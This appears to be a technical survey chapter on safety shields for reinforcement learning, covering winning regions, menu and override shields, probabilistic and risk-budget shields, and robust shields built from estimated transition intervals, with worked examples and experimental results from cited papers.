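
### Computing the winning region

The winning region is the set of states from which the agent can avoid a violation for ever, whatever the environment does. The computation starts with all states that do not themselves violate the rule, a set $F$. It then repeatedly removes every state in which no action keeps all possible successors inside the current set:

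$$W_0=F,\qquad W_{k+1}=\{s\in W_k:\text{ some action } a \text{ has } \mathrm{Post}(s,a)\subseteq W_k\}.$$

Here $\mathrm{Post}(s,a)$ is the set of states that could follow action $a$ in state $s$. When a round removes nothing, the remaining set is the winning region $W$. The shield allows an action in a state of $W$ exactly when every possible successor is in $W$.

Four cells, A to D, lie in a row from left to right, with a wall to the left of A and a pit to the right of D. The agent can move left or right. Cells C and D are icy, so if the agent tries to move left from either one, it may slide right instead.

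| Cell | Left may lead to | Right may lead to |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | B |
| B | A | C |
| C | B or D | D |
| D | C or the pit | the pit |

- The first round removes D, because either move could end in the pit.
- The second round removes C. Moving left from C could lead to D, which is no longer in the set, and moving right certainly does.
- The third round removes nothing, because moving left from A or B leads to A.

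The winning region is therefore A and B. The shield allows both moves in A but only "left" in B, so it first intervenes when the agent is still three moves from the pit.

In the tank, the shield stops the agent from opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because the valve must then stay open for three seconds, which could add 6 litres if nothing flows out. The shield also keeps an open valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, because the tank could lose 3 litres before the valve can open again.

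Könighofer and colleagues compute the same region by working backwards from the violating states, in time proportional to the size of the graph. They report that current methods can handle environments with billions of states, partly because the model can leave out anything irrelevant to safety, such as the drone's destination.

### Events that nobody can block

Supervisory control theory makes the same allowance for bad luck through uncontrollable events, which a supervisor cannot disable. Raman and colleagues point out that an MDP usually absorbs an event of this kind, such as a fault, into its transition probabilities. This is enough for maximising expected reward, but if the event matters to a safety rule, the model has to represent it explicitly.

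Raman and colleagues use two factory robots to illustrate the controllability condition, under which no uncontrollable event may turn a permitted sequence into a forbidden one. The first robot carries items to a buffer that holds one item, and the second takes them from there to a processing station. Each robot must deliver an item within five steps of picking it up. If the first robot picks up an item while the buffer is full, and the second breaks down before emptying it, the first may miss its deadline. The breakdown is uncontrollable, so the five-step rule fails the condition. Raman and colleagues fix this by letting the first robot pick up an item only when the buffer is empty.

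The winning region blocks this action because, although harmless in itself, it leaves the agent dependent on luck. Such blocking can also be very restrictive. If the second robot can break down just after picking up an item, the only way to guarantee that it meets its own deadline is never to let it pick anything up.

### Menus and overrides

A shield can intervene before or after the agent chooses an action. A menu shield, which Alshiekh and colleagues call preemptive, gives the agent a list of allowed actions. An override shield, which they call post-posed, checks the agent's choice and replaces it if it is unsafe.

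The two kinds of shield are interchangeable as far as safety is concerned. In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026), Heck, Macák and colleagues show how to convert each into the other. The choices an override shield would leave unchanged form a menu, and adding a way to replace choices that are not on a menu turns it into an override shield.

They differ in how they affect learning. Let $x=(s,q)$ combine the state of the environment with the state of the shield, and let $\lambda(x)$ be the set of actions allowed there. With a menu, the agent picks $a_t$ from $\lambda(x_t)$, and the Q-learning update takes its maximum over allowed actions only:

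$$Q(x_t,a_t)\leftarrow(1-\alpha_t)\,Q(x_t,a_t)+\alpha_t\Big[r_t+\gamma\max_{a'\in\lambda(x_{t+1})}Q(x_{t+1},a')\Big].$$

With an override, the agent may choose one action and see the result of another. On the small grid with the forbidden cell, suppose the agent chooses "right" at the start and the shield substitutes "up". The agent updates its entry for "up" as usual, but the designer has to decide what to do with the entry for "right". Alshiekh and colleagues consider two options:

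- The agent can record a punishment for "right", which teaches it to avoid that choice without ever entering the forbidden cell.
- It can give "right" the same reward as "up". The two entries then approach the same value, because both choices have the same effect while the shield is active.

Neither option guarantees that the final policy avoids the unsafe choice, so the shield stays active after training. Könighofer and colleagues instead recommend assigning the reward to the action the shield carried out.

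An override can work with an agent that has finished learning and has no information about the shield. During training, however, repeated substitutions can slow exploration. To reduce this problem, the agent can submit several ranked actions, and the shield takes the first safe one. The agent can then update the entries for all the rejected actions in the same step.

### What the shield guarantees

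Alshiekh and colleagues prove that an agent behind the shield never violates the rule if the abstraction is correct and the agent starts in the winning region. Every state in the region has at least one allowed action, so the agent can't get stuck, and every allowed action keeps the agent in the region.

They also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible. Heck and colleagues state that, for an exact model, the shield never changes the actions of a policy that has no chance of violating the rule. In a state removed in round $k$, every action has a possible outcome that is either a violation or a state removed in an earlier round. Whatever the agent does there, it has a positive probability of a violation within $k$ steps. A policy with no chance of violation can therefore never enter such a state, so the shield never blocks its actions.

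This second guarantee is weaker when the model is rough. If the abstraction includes a slide that cannot happen, the shield may block a safe action. The proof then shows only that the action would be risky in some environment consistent with the abstraction.

Leaving something that can happen out of the model is worse, because it undermines safety. In *NeuroSymbolic Robustness Analysis for Discrete Systems with Respect to Transition Deviations* (2026), Shih, Lim and colleagues study a supervisor for a machine that puts parts into a buffer with room for one. A language model proposed 18 physically plausible departures from the system's model, and the supervisor still prevented overflow when 15 of them were possible at once. The buffer overflowed when an attempt to unload it left the part in place, because the supervisor treated the buffer as empty and admitted another part.

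The original shield also stops protecting the agent once an observation contradicts the abstraction. The game counts this as a win for the agent, so the shield allows every action from then on. A designer who doubts the model would therefore need a separate fallback, such as braking or landing.

### Learning the restricted optimum

As with the static bans on the small grid, removing the blocked actions from the product model leaves a smaller MDP on which Q-learning converges under the usual conditions. If the model contains exactly the transitions that can occur, the policies in this smaller MDP are those that never violate the rule, so the best of them is the restricted optimum.

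With an override, the agent can still choose unsafe actions, but each has the same effect as the safe action that replaces it. The convergence argument then requires the shield to choose substitutes by a fixed rule. If the rule kept changing, the effects of unsafe actions would change too, and the agent would no longer face a fixed MDP.

The agent's table generally has to include the state of the shield. For example, when the tank is half full, the agent is allowed to close the valve if it has been open for a minute but not if it has just opened, and these two situations can have different values. The ordinary table is enough if the rule only forbids certain states and the model needs no memory beyond the current observation.

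The best policy under the restrictions may be worse than the best policy without them. On the small grid, the shield blocks the moves into the forbidden cell, so the agent learns the detour worth 7.29 instead of the direct route worth 9. Under some rules, Chen's agent can avoid this loss by learning about an action on visits where it is permitted. Here the shield blocks "right" on every visit to the start, so the agent can't learn about it this way.

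### The original experiments

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on five tasks. In the first two, a robot had to visit coloured regions of a small grid in a set order. These tasks used tables of Q-values and exact models of the grids. The car task and the video game Seaquest used neural networks.

| Task | Rule | Time to compute the shield |
|---|---|---|
| 9×9 grid | No crashes into walls; at most two consecutive steps on a bomb | 2 seconds |
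| 15×9 grid | No crashes into walls or a moving opponent | 0.6 seconds |
| Car driving around a block | No crashes into walls | 2 seconds |
| Seaquest | Surface before oxygen runs out; no surfacing with enough oxygen and no divers | not reported |
| Water tank | No overflow or running dry; keep each valve setting for three steps | under 1 second |

In the grids, only agents without a shield received negative rewards, and the shielded agents tended to learn faster. On the larger grid, only the agent that ranked three actions and received no punishment when the shield corrected its choice found the best path. Agents that submitted a single action or were punished for corrected choices settled on worse paths. On the smaller grid, the ordinary unshielded agent reached the maximum reward, but an unshielded agent with a large penalty for violations did not.

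The car's shield relied only on which sides of the car were within 60 pixels of a wall. The shielded car never crashed, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training. In Seaquest, the shield prevented violations without changing the agent's performance. In the water tank, Q-learning and SARSA agents reached an optimal policy with or without a shield, but sooner with one.

These results show that a shield can speed up learning, but they provide little evidence about how much reward an agent gives up by obeying the rule. In the grid and car tasks, the unshielded agents lost reward for violations, so obeying the rule was already part of earning a high reward. With a shield, the agent does not have to learn that part by trial and error. A fair test of how much reward obedience gives up would need a task in which an agent can earn more by breaking the rule.

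More recent work reproduces the speed-up with better tools. Könighofer and colleagues trained a delivery drone to avoid a second drone, which they modelled as trying to collide with it. Over five runs, the shielded agent never violated the rule and converged in a fraction of the time the unshielded agent needed, although both ended with similar rewards. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) automates the modelling for a family of grid environments. A single function call generates the model, and the program computes the shield once, before training.

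### When almost every action carries some risk

The main objection to the classical shield is that it treats a one-in-a-million accident like a certain one. In the row of cells above, suppose B is icy too. Moving left from B could now lead to C, so the third round removes B, and the only action still allowed is pushing against the wall in A. If A is also icy, the winning region is empty and no shield exists. Both results hold however rarely the agent slips. When no shield exists, Könighofer and colleagues say the practical remedy is to lower the safety requirement.

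The shield can also reduce reward out of proportion to the risk it removes. Suppose that on the small grid, any move from the upper cell of column 3 has a one-in-a-million chance of sliding the agent into the forbidden cell below. This barely changes the detour's expected return, but the shield now blocks the detour. The best remaining plan is to step left for 3 points instead of earning about 7.29.

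Heck and colleagues measured how much a classical shield blocks in four random environments. They used a greedy agent that ignored safety, a timid agent trained to prefer safe choices, and an agent that acted at random. The table gives the share of actions that the shield allowed.

| Environment | States | Greedy | Timid | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery corridor with a pit | 15 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 11.6% |
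| Power management | 797 | 77.1% | 98.1% | 79.8% |
| Drone delivery | 1,859 | 20.7% | 55.4% | 72.2% |
| Drone delivery, larger version | about 87,000 | 16.0% | 98.7% | 76.2% |

The objection is therefore serious in some environments and minor in others. In the corridor, the greedy agent had a 12.5 per cent chance of reaching the pit without a shield, and the shield reduced this to zero by blocking 98 per cent of the agent's actions. In the larger drone environment, the timid agent's risk without a shield was only 1.6 per cent, and the shield rarely intervened.

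Könighofer and colleagues found a similar drawback in a task where a drone had to deliver a package past buildings. In each cell, the wind had a 5 per cent chance of pushing the drone off course. A shield that allowed no risk over the next 20 steps made the drone fly all the way around a building, and that drone earned a lower final reward than drones whose shields allowed a small risk.

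## Permitting a fixed probability of violation

A designer who finds the classical shield too strict can permit a small probability of violation per episode, such as 5 per cent. The shield must then keep the total risk over the episode within that limit, which is harder than forbidding all risk. An action that is acceptable by itself may exceed the limit when combined with the other risks the agent takes.

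### Judging each action separately

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields*, compute the risk of each action from a model of the environment. Let $m(s,a)$ be the probability of a violation if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and behaves as safely as possible from then on. Let $m(s)$ be the lowest such value in $s$. Their δ-shield allows the action if

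$$\delta\,m(s,a)\le m(s),$$

where the designer chooses $\delta$ between 0 and 1. At 1, the shield allows only the safest actions. At 0.5, it allows actions with up to twice the minimum risk, and at 0 it allows everything. The test is relative because some states are dangerous whatever the agent does, and a fixed limit could block every action there. The δ-shield always leaves the safest action available.

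Under the relative test, if some action carries no risk, $m(s)$ is zero, and any positive $\delta$ blocks every risky action, however small the risk. Heck and colleagues found that the δ-shield therefore behaved just like the classical shield in their four environments, so they also tested an additive version, which limits the difference between the two risks instead of their ratio.

Jansen and colleagues tested the δ-shield on the video game Pac-Man, in which the agent collects dots in a maze while ghosts chase it. They learned how the ghosts move by observing them in small mazes, then computed the probability of capture within the next ten steps. The model for this computation leaves out the dots, which reduces it from about $10^{50}$ states to about $10^{12}$ in the classic maze. The table shows averages over 300 training episodes.

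| Maze | Ghosts | Wins without shield | Wins with shield | Score without shield | Score with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9×7 | 1 | 4% | 84% | −360 | 535 |
| 17×6 | 2 | 4% | 40% | −196 | 254 |
| 17×10 | 3 | 1% | 7% | −221 | −41 |
| 27×25 | 4 | 0% | 0% | −129 | 340 |

The game ends only when the agent collects every dot or a ghost catches it. In the largest maze, the ghosts therefore caught the shielded agent in practically every episode, and its score rose because it collected more dots before being caught. Jansen and colleagues attribute the losses to the ten-step horizon, which is too short to keep three or four ghosts from surrounding the agent. With a longer horizon, errors in the learned model accumulate, and the long-run probability of capture is often 1 anyway.

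### How permitted risks add up

The definition of $m(s,a)$ assumes that the agent acts as safely as possible after the current step, but the shield lets the agent take another risk at the next step. No choice of horizon fixes this weakness. Jansen and colleagues warn that a sequence of bad choices may lead to a violation with high probability.

Heck and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that makes two choices in a row. Each time, it can take a safe action or one with a 0.1 chance of causing an immediate violation. After both choices, it faces another, unavoidable 0.1 chance of a violation. Suppose the limit is 0.2.

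| Risky actions taken | Probability of a violation |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1 |
| One | $1-0.9^2=0.19$ |
| Both | $1-0.9^3=0.271$ |

The agent can take one risky action without exceeding the limit, but not two. At each choice, the δ-shield compares a risk of 0.19 with a minimum of 0.1. If $\delta$ is at most about 0.526, the shield allows both risky actions and the agent can exceed the limit. If $\delta$ is higher, the shield blocks both, although one would be acceptable. No value of $\delta$ allows exactly one, because the risky action at the second choice is acceptable only if the agent took the safe action at the first, and the δ-shield does not record which action the agent took.

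Jansen and colleagues mention a stricter alternative, which limits the risk of each action assuming that the agent behaves as dangerously as possible afterwards. This would give a real guarantee, but it might leave the agent with no allowed action in some states.

### No shield can be both safe and fully permissive

A shield with memory could handle the example above, but Heck and colleagues prove that memory is not enough in general. The classical shield guarantees that every policy behind it is safe and that the shield never interferes with a policy that was already safe. For any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is a five-state environment in which no shield, even one with memory, can guarantee both.

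The proof for a limit of 0.5 uses an environment with two branches. The agent is first sent left or right at random, with equal probability. On either side, it can take a safe action or a risky one that is certain to cause a violation. A policy that takes the risky action only on the left, or only on the right, has a 0.5 probability of a violation, which is just within the limit. A policy that takes it on both sides is certain to cause a violation.

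Now suppose that an agent arrives on the left and chooses the risky action.

- If the shield blocks the action, it interferes with the policy that takes the risk only on the left, which is safe.
- If the shield allows the action, it has to block the risky action on the right, or an agent that takes both risks would be certain to cause a violation. It then interferes with the policy that takes the risk only on the right, which is also safe.

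Either way, the shield blocks a safe policy. Whether it should block a risky action on the left depends on what the agent would have done on the right, but the agent visits only one side in each episode. Adjusting the transition probabilities extends the argument to any other limit between 0 and 1. The conflict disappears at a limit of zero, because a risky action on the left is then unacceptable whatever the agent would do on the right.

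### Optimistic, pessimistic and saturated shields

Any shield for a probabilistic limit must therefore weaken one guarantee. Heck and colleagues define three kinds of shield, which differ in their assumptions about the branches the agent did not visit.

The optimistic shield adds up the risk that the agent has taken beyond the minimum:

$$\sum_k \Pr(h_k)\,\big[m(s_k,d_k)-m(s_k)\big].$$

Here $d_k$ is the agent's choice at step $k$, which may be a random mixture of actions, and $m(s_k,d_k)$ is the average risk of that mixture. The factor $\Pr(h_k)$ is the probability of reaching that point. The shield allows each choice as long as the sum does not exceed the limit minus $m(s_0)$.

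In the example with two choices in a row, this allowance is $0.2-0.1=0.1$. The first risky action uses up $0.19-0.1=0.09$. The second would add $0.9\times0.09=0.081$, so the shield blocks it. If the agent chose between the two actions with equal probability at the first choice, it would use up only 0.045. The optimistic shield never interferes with a safe policy, but its sum omits risks taken in other branches, so the total risk can exceed the limit.

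The pessimistic shield assumes the opposite, that the agent behaves as dangerously as possible in every other branch. It adds up how much safer the agent's choices have been than the most dangerous ones available, and allows a risky action only when this total is at least as large as the gap between the worst possible risk and the limit. With two choices in a row, the gap is $0.271-0.2=0.071$. The shield replaces the first risky action with the safe one, which lowers the worst possible risk by 0.081. This is more than the gap, so the shield allows the second risky action. This shield always keeps the agent within the limit, but it may block safe policies.

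A saturated shield also keeps the agent within the limit, and no other safe shield allows all the same policies and more. In the environment with two branches, one saturated shield allows the risky action only on the left and another allows it only on the right. A third lets the agent take it with a probability of up to 0.5 on each side. Heck and colleagues prove that a saturated shield always exists, but there are usually many, and the choice between them determines which safe policies are excluded.

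The table compares the shields for an agent that always tries to take the risky action.

| Shield | Violations with two choices in a row (limit 0.2) | Violations with two branches (limit 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| δ-shield, $\delta>0$ | 0.271 or 0.1, depending on $\delta$ | 0 |
| Optimistic | 0.19 | 1 |
| Pessimistic | 0.19 | 0 |
| Saturated | 0.19 | at most 0.5 |

Heck and colleagues show how to approach a saturated shield step by step, but they give no algorithm that computes one outright. They start with a shield that allows only the safest actions and go through a log of the agent's past choices. They add a choice to the shield if even the most dangerous policy that the enlarged shield allows would stay within the limit. The order matters because choices added early can leave too little of the allowed risk for later ones.

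An online version needs no log. It adds permissions after each episode, so it blocks a risky choice the first time and may allow it from the next episode on. The update has to wait until the episode ends. If the shield with two branches added permissions during the episode, an agent that landed on the left would get permission for the risky action there, because the shield had not yet permitted anything on the right. An agent that landed on the right would get permission for the same reason, so a violation would be certain.

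### How much the new shields allow

Heck and colleagues tested the shields on the same four environments as the classical shield. The table shows the greedy agent's results at a limit of 0.2. Each entry gives the probability of a violation, followed by the share of actions the shield allowed.

| Environment | No shield | Additive δ-shield | Online shield | Shield built from a log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
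| Slippery corridor | 0.125 | 0.125; 73.5% | 0.125; 93.6% | 0.125; 96.8% |
| Power management | 0.479 | 0.479; 100% | 0.062; 87.0% | 0.097; 90.8% |
| Drone delivery | 0.240 | 0.240; 100% | 0.160; 53.8% | 0.200; 65.6% |
| Drone delivery, larger version | 0.912 | 0.139; 91.5% | 0.197; 73.3% | 0.200; 74.3% |

The additive δ-shield exceeded the limit in two environments, where it allowed every action. The online shield and the shield built from a log always kept the agent within the limit. In the drone environments, they allowed more than half of the agent's actions, whereas the classical shield allowed about a fifth or less. Of the simpler designs, the pessimistic shield was about as strict as the classical one, and the optimistic shield had no advantage over the additive δ-shield.

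The online shield helped much less when the agent acted at random. In the smaller drone environment, it allowed 72.2 per cent of the random agent's actions, the same share as the classical shield. This is probably because a random agent rarely repeats a history, so permissions from earlier episodes seldom apply. This matters for exploration because a learning agent behaves most randomly at the start. The agents in these experiments had fixed policies, so the results do not show how well an agent would learn behind such a shield.

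### Giving the agent a risk budget

Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, require the agent to declare in advance how much risk it will take in each branch. Every state comes with a risk budget $q$, which is an upper limit on the probability of a violation from that point on. The agent starts with the full limit $p$ as its budget. At each step it chooses an action $a$ and declares a budget $q(s')$ for every state $s'$ that might follow. The shield accepts the choice if

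$$q(s')\ge m(s')\ \text{ for every } s',\qquad \sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,q(s')\le q.$$

The first condition ensures the agent can keep to the budget in every state it might reach. The second requires that the expected next budget does not exceed the current one. An unsafe state has $m(s')=1$, so its budget must be 1. If the agent randomises between actions, the second condition applies to the average over those actions.

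Suppose the agent has a risk budget of 0.1 and its action leads left or right with equal probability. Both successor states are safe, and the agent could avoid all further risk from either one.

| Declared for left | Declared for right | Expected next budget | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | yes |
| 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.1 | yes |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.1 | yes |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.15 | no |

Suppose the agent declares 0.2 for left and 0 for right. If it lands on the left, it may take an action with a 0.2 chance of causing a violation. It must then declare zero for the safe outcome, because the unsafe outcome uses $0.2\times1=0.2$, the whole budget. If it lands on the right, it must avoid all risk. At the earlier step, the probability of a violation is therefore $0.5\times0.2+0.5\times0=0.1$, which matches the original budget. If the right carried an unavoidable risk of 0.04, the agent would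 have to declare at least 0.04 there and could declare at most 0.16 for left.

Under the safety theorem, any policy based on the current state and budget has a probability of at most $p$ of ever reaching an unsafe state. The proof uses induction to show that, from a state with budget $q$, the probability of a violation within $n$ steps is at most $q$. This is true for $n=0$, because a safe state is not a violation and an unsafe state has a budget of 1. If it is true for $n$ steps, the probability of a violation within $n+1$ steps is at most the expected next budget, which is at most $q$. The proof does not depend on how well the agent has learned, so the bound applies from the first episode.

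By the optimality theorem, the best policy behind the shield earns as much as the restricted optimum for the limit $p$. Any policy that meets the limit can pass the shield by declaring its true probability of a violation from each successor. This result requires exact values of $m$. In practice, the designer approximates them from above, because an underestimate could let the agent accept a budget it cannot meet. As the approximation improves, the best reward behind the shield approaches that of the restricted optimum, provided some policy has a risk strictly below $p$.

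The theorem guarantees that a best policy is available, but not that the agent will find it. A budget can be any number between 0 and 1, so the shielded problem has infinitely many states, and the convergence theorem for Q-learning with a finite table does not apply. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues train a neural network instead.

### Why declared budgets avoid the impossibility result

The environment with two branches shows why these theorems do not contradict the one by Heck and colleagues. With a limit of 0.5, an agent that intends to take the risky action only on the left declares a budget of 1 for left and 0 for right before it moves left or right at random. An agent that intends to take it only on the right declares the reverse. The shield accepts either declaration. It rejects a budget of 1 on each side, because the expected next budget would be 1.

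The impossibility proof works because, once the agent has arrived on the left and chosen the risky action, a shield cannot distinguish a safe policy from an unsafe one. The declared budgets provide the missing information, but the agent has to learn to declare them. A finished controller that outputs only actions cannot run behind this shield unless something else sets the budgets, whereas the shields of Heck and colleagues accept any policy.

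### Experiments with the risk-budget shield

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested their shield on two grids with bombs, two grids with a bridge over lava, a media-streaming task and a version of Pac-Man. They trained the agents with PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm for neural networks. The shielded agent stayed within the limit throughout training in every task, and earned the maximum reward or close to it on the bomb and bridge grids. It learned slightly more slowly than an unshielded agent on most tasks. The slowdown was much larger on the bridge grids, where the direct route was too dangerous and the agent had to find a detour.

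The shielded agent also outperformed two common methods for learning under a cost limit, PPO-Lagrangian and CPO. Both learned to respect the limit but often earned little reward. The comparison favours the shield, because only the shield had the transition probabilities relevant to safety. The strict limits of 0.001 to 0.05 may also have contributed to their low reward. When the researchers raised the limit to 0.5, CPO reached roughly the optimal policy on the media-streaming task and the smaller bomb grid, though still more slowly than the shielded agent.

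### Learning the risk estimate

Later work extends the risk-budget shield to models with uncertain probabilities. *PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) uses no model, and limits the expected discounted cost of an episode instead of the probability of a violation. During training, the agent learns to estimate the lowest expected cost that can follow each action. It also declares a budget for each action it might take. If the average declared budget is too high, the shield mixes just enough of the action with the lowest estimated cost into the agent's choice to bring the average back within the budget.

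The guarantee now depends on the accuracy of the estimate. Let $x_0$ be the starting budget, $\gamma_c$ the discount factor for costs and $\Delta$ the largest error in the estimate. If $x_0$ is large enough to cover the lowest estimated cost, the expected cost is at most

$$x_0+\frac{2\Delta}{1-\gamma_c}.$$

In the experiments, $\gamma_c$ was 0.995, so the bound multiplies the error by 400. An error of 0.01 could therefore add 4 to the expected cost, when the limits were 5 and 10.

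Exploration adds another term. If the agent takes an arbitrary action with probability $\xi$ at each step, and no step costs more than $c_{\max}$, the bound grows by

$$\frac{\xi\,c_{\max}}{(1-\gamma_c)\,\big(1-(1-\xi)\gamma_c\big)}.$$

With a maximum cost of 1 per step and arbitrary actions on 1 per cent of steps, the bound is about 134. The highest possible cost is 200, so the bound guarantees very little. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues suggest lowering the starting budget to compensate for exploration. For a limit of 10, this works only if the agent takes arbitrary actions on fewer than about one step in 3,800.

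The estimate is also likely to be least accurate early in training, when the agent has little experience. Nobody can measure $\Delta$ without knowing the true costs. For a tabular agent, the paper relies on the convergence of Q-learning to reduce the error to zero. This convergence requires the agent to keep exploring, including actions that the shield may rarely allow.

ProSh preserves the best policy only in deterministic environments, because the agent cannot divide its budget freely among successors. Each successor's budget is its lowest estimated cost plus a surplus that is the same for all successors. Suppose that in the environment with two branches, the risky action earns 10 points on the left and 2 on the right, the safe action earns nothing, and a violation costs 1. With a limit of 0.5 and no discounting, the best policy takes the risk only on the left and earns 5 on average. Under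 ProSh, both sides get a budget of 0.5, so the agent can take the risky action only half the time on each side and earns 3 on average. The paper suggests that an agent could learn which successors should get more of the budget, but leaves this to future work.

ProSh did much better in practice than these bounds suggest. The tests covered six simulated robot tasks with continuous states, with three runs per task. ProSh's cost stayed within the limit throughout training on both running tasks, and after a few steps on both circling tasks. On the two tasks that involved reaching a goal past hazards, it stayed within the limit on average, with some variation between runs. PPO-Saute, the only other method that was consistently safe, often earned much less reward. These results are encouraging, but they come from neural networks on particular tasks and do not show that the estimate would be accurate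 enough elsewhere.

### A limit per episode is not a limit on training

All of these limits apply to a single episode, and training usually takes many. If each episode carries a 5 per cent risk of violation, the expected number of violations over 10,000 episodes is 500. This is true even if the agent's policy changes between episodes, because the expected number is the sum of the risks of the individual episodes.

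The experiments with the risk-budget shield were much shorter, but their limits still allowed several violations. The table assumes that every episode ran to its maximum length. If episodes ended sooner, the agent completed more of them in the same number of steps, so the limits allowed more violations in total.

| Task | Limit per episode | Episodes in training | Expected violations allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
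| Media streaming | 0.001 | 625 | 0.6 |
| Smaller bomb grid | 0.05 | 250 | 12.5 |
| Larger bomb grid | 0.05 | 400 | 20 |
| Each bridge grid | 0.01 | 333 | 3.3 |
| Pac-Man | 0.01 | 500 | 5 |

Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall describe this training as free of constraint violations, meaning that the probability of falling into the lava stayed within the limit in each episode, though the agent could still fall in.

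Murali and colleagues set a much stricter standard, allowing a 5 per cent chance of any violation in the whole of training. A designer who wanted the same assurance over 10,000 episodes could divide the 5 per cent equally among them, which gives a limit of 0.000005 per episode. The designer can meet this limit only if some policy is that safe. If even the safest policy carries a 1 per cent risk per episode, the expected number of violations over 10,000 episodes is at least 100, whichever shield the designer uses.

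## Building a shield when transition probabilities are unknown

The shields described so far rely on exact transition probabilities, which a designer rarely has. In the Pac-Man experiments, Jansen and colleagues estimated how the ghosts move and then treated the estimates as exact. With only a few observations, the estimated probability of a dangerous transition can easily be too low, and the shield then permits more risk than the designer intended. A more cautious method replaces each estimate with an interval of plausible values and builds the shield for the worst case within those intervals.

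### From counts to intervals

Suppose an agent has taken action $a$ in state $s$ a total of $N$ times and landed in an unsafe state $k$ times. The estimated risk is $k/N$. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of many independent trials is likely to be from its true value, gives the margin of error

$$\eta=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2N}}.$$

With probability at least $1-\delta$, the true risk is within $\eta$ of the estimate. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) uses this bound to build a shield from a fixed set of recorded transitions.

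Let the estimated risk be 0.05, the limit 0.1 and $\delta$ 0.05.

| Trials | Violations | Margin | Highest plausible risk | Shield's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 0.136 | 0.186 | block |
| 10,000 | 500 | 0.014 | 0.064 | allow |

The estimate is the same in both rows, but after 100 trials the true risk could still be well above the limit. If the estimate stays at 0.05, the shield first allows the action after 738 trials. Halving the margin takes four times as many trials, so an action whose risk is close to the limit stays blocked for a long time. An action with an estimated risk of 0.09 would stay blocked for about 18,400 trials.

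The shield is reliable only if the intervals for all of the model's transitions are correct at once, so Galesloot and colleagues divide $\delta$ equally among the transitions. Because $\delta$ appears inside a logarithm, dividing it adds relatively few trials. With 1,000 transitions, the action in the example needs 2,120 trials instead of 738.

Hoeffding's margin is the same for rare and common events, although the observed frequency of a rare event varies less. The Clopper–Pearson interval uses the exact binomial distribution, so it is narrower for rare events. For 5 violations in 100 trials, its upper bound on the risk is 0.113, compared with 0.186 for Hoeffding's. If an action has never caused a violation, the Clopper–Pearson bound falls below the limit of 0.1 after 36 trials, while Hoeffding's takes 185.

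No number of trials can prove that a transition is impossible. In *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes*, Suilen, Parker and colleagues (2022) therefore assume that the designer knows which transitions can occur but not how likely they are. Galesloot and colleagues assume the same.

### Planning against the worst model

An interval MDP gives each transition probability as an interval instead of a single number. A robust MDP is more general and allows any set of possible transition probabilities. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) describes a robust MDP as a game between the agent, which chooses actions to maximise its reward, and an imaginary opponent called nature, which chooses probabilities from the set to minimise that reward.

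When the aim is to avoid violations, nature chooses the probabilities that make a violation most likely. Let $\mathcal P(s,a)$ be the set of distributions over next states that fit the intervals. The worst-case risk $\bar m$ is 1 in unsafe states, and elsewhere it satisfies

$$\bar m(s,a)=\max_{P\in\mathcal P(s,a)}\sum_{s'}P(s')\,\bar m(s'),\qquad \bar m(s)=\min_a\bar m(s,a).$$

Suppose an action can lead to three places.

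| Next state | Risk from there | Interval | Worst model | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe cell | 0 | 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Icy cell | 0.2 | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| Pit | 1 | 0.02 to 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

The worst model sets every probability to its lower bound, then gives the remaining probability to the most dangerous states first. The action's risk is $0.1+0.3\times0.2=0.16$ in this model and 0.056 in the best model. If the risk limit is 0.1, a robust shield blocks the action because it uses the worst model, while an optimistic shield allows it because it uses the best.

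These equations use the worst-case transition probabilities separately for each state–action pair, a property called rectangularity. This keeps the computation efficient but can exaggerate the danger. For example, if the same ice covers the whole grid, every cell is equally slippery, but the equations can treat each cell as slippery for whichever action would be most harmed by slipping. Without rectangularity, finding an optimal policy is NP-hard in general.

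Galesloot and colleagues build a shield that allows an action if its worst-case risk is below a threshold. They prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the risk of every allowed action is also below the threshold in the real environment, provided the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards. Their shield, like the δ-shield, ignores risks the agent has already taken.

The agent learns entirely from recorded data, so the safety of data collection depends on whoever recorded it. The experiments covered four tasks, with 1,000 repetitions of each experiment. The shield helped most when data were scarce. In a maze with two ghosts, even the worst 1 per cent of shielded runs earned more on average than the typical unshielded run at every dataset size.

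### A risk budget that holds for every plausible model

Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, extend the risk-budget shield to robust MDPs. The budgets $q(s')$ that the agent declares for the next states must now average no more than the current budget $q$ under every plausible distribution:

$$\max_{P\in\mathcal P(s,a)}\sum_{s'}P(s')\,q(s')\le q.$$

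Each declared budget must also be at least the worst-case risk from that state.

Suppose the budget is 0.1 and an action leads left with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6, and right otherwise. If the probability of left were known to be 0.5, the agent could declare a next budget of 0.2 for left and 0 for right. The robust shield rejects this because the expected next budget could be as high as $0.6\times0.2=0.12$. If the agent declares 0 for right, it can declare at most about 0.167 for left. It can still declare 0.1 for both, because the expected next budget is then 0.1 whatever the probability. Uncertainty therefore reduces how much risk the agent can concentrate in one branch.

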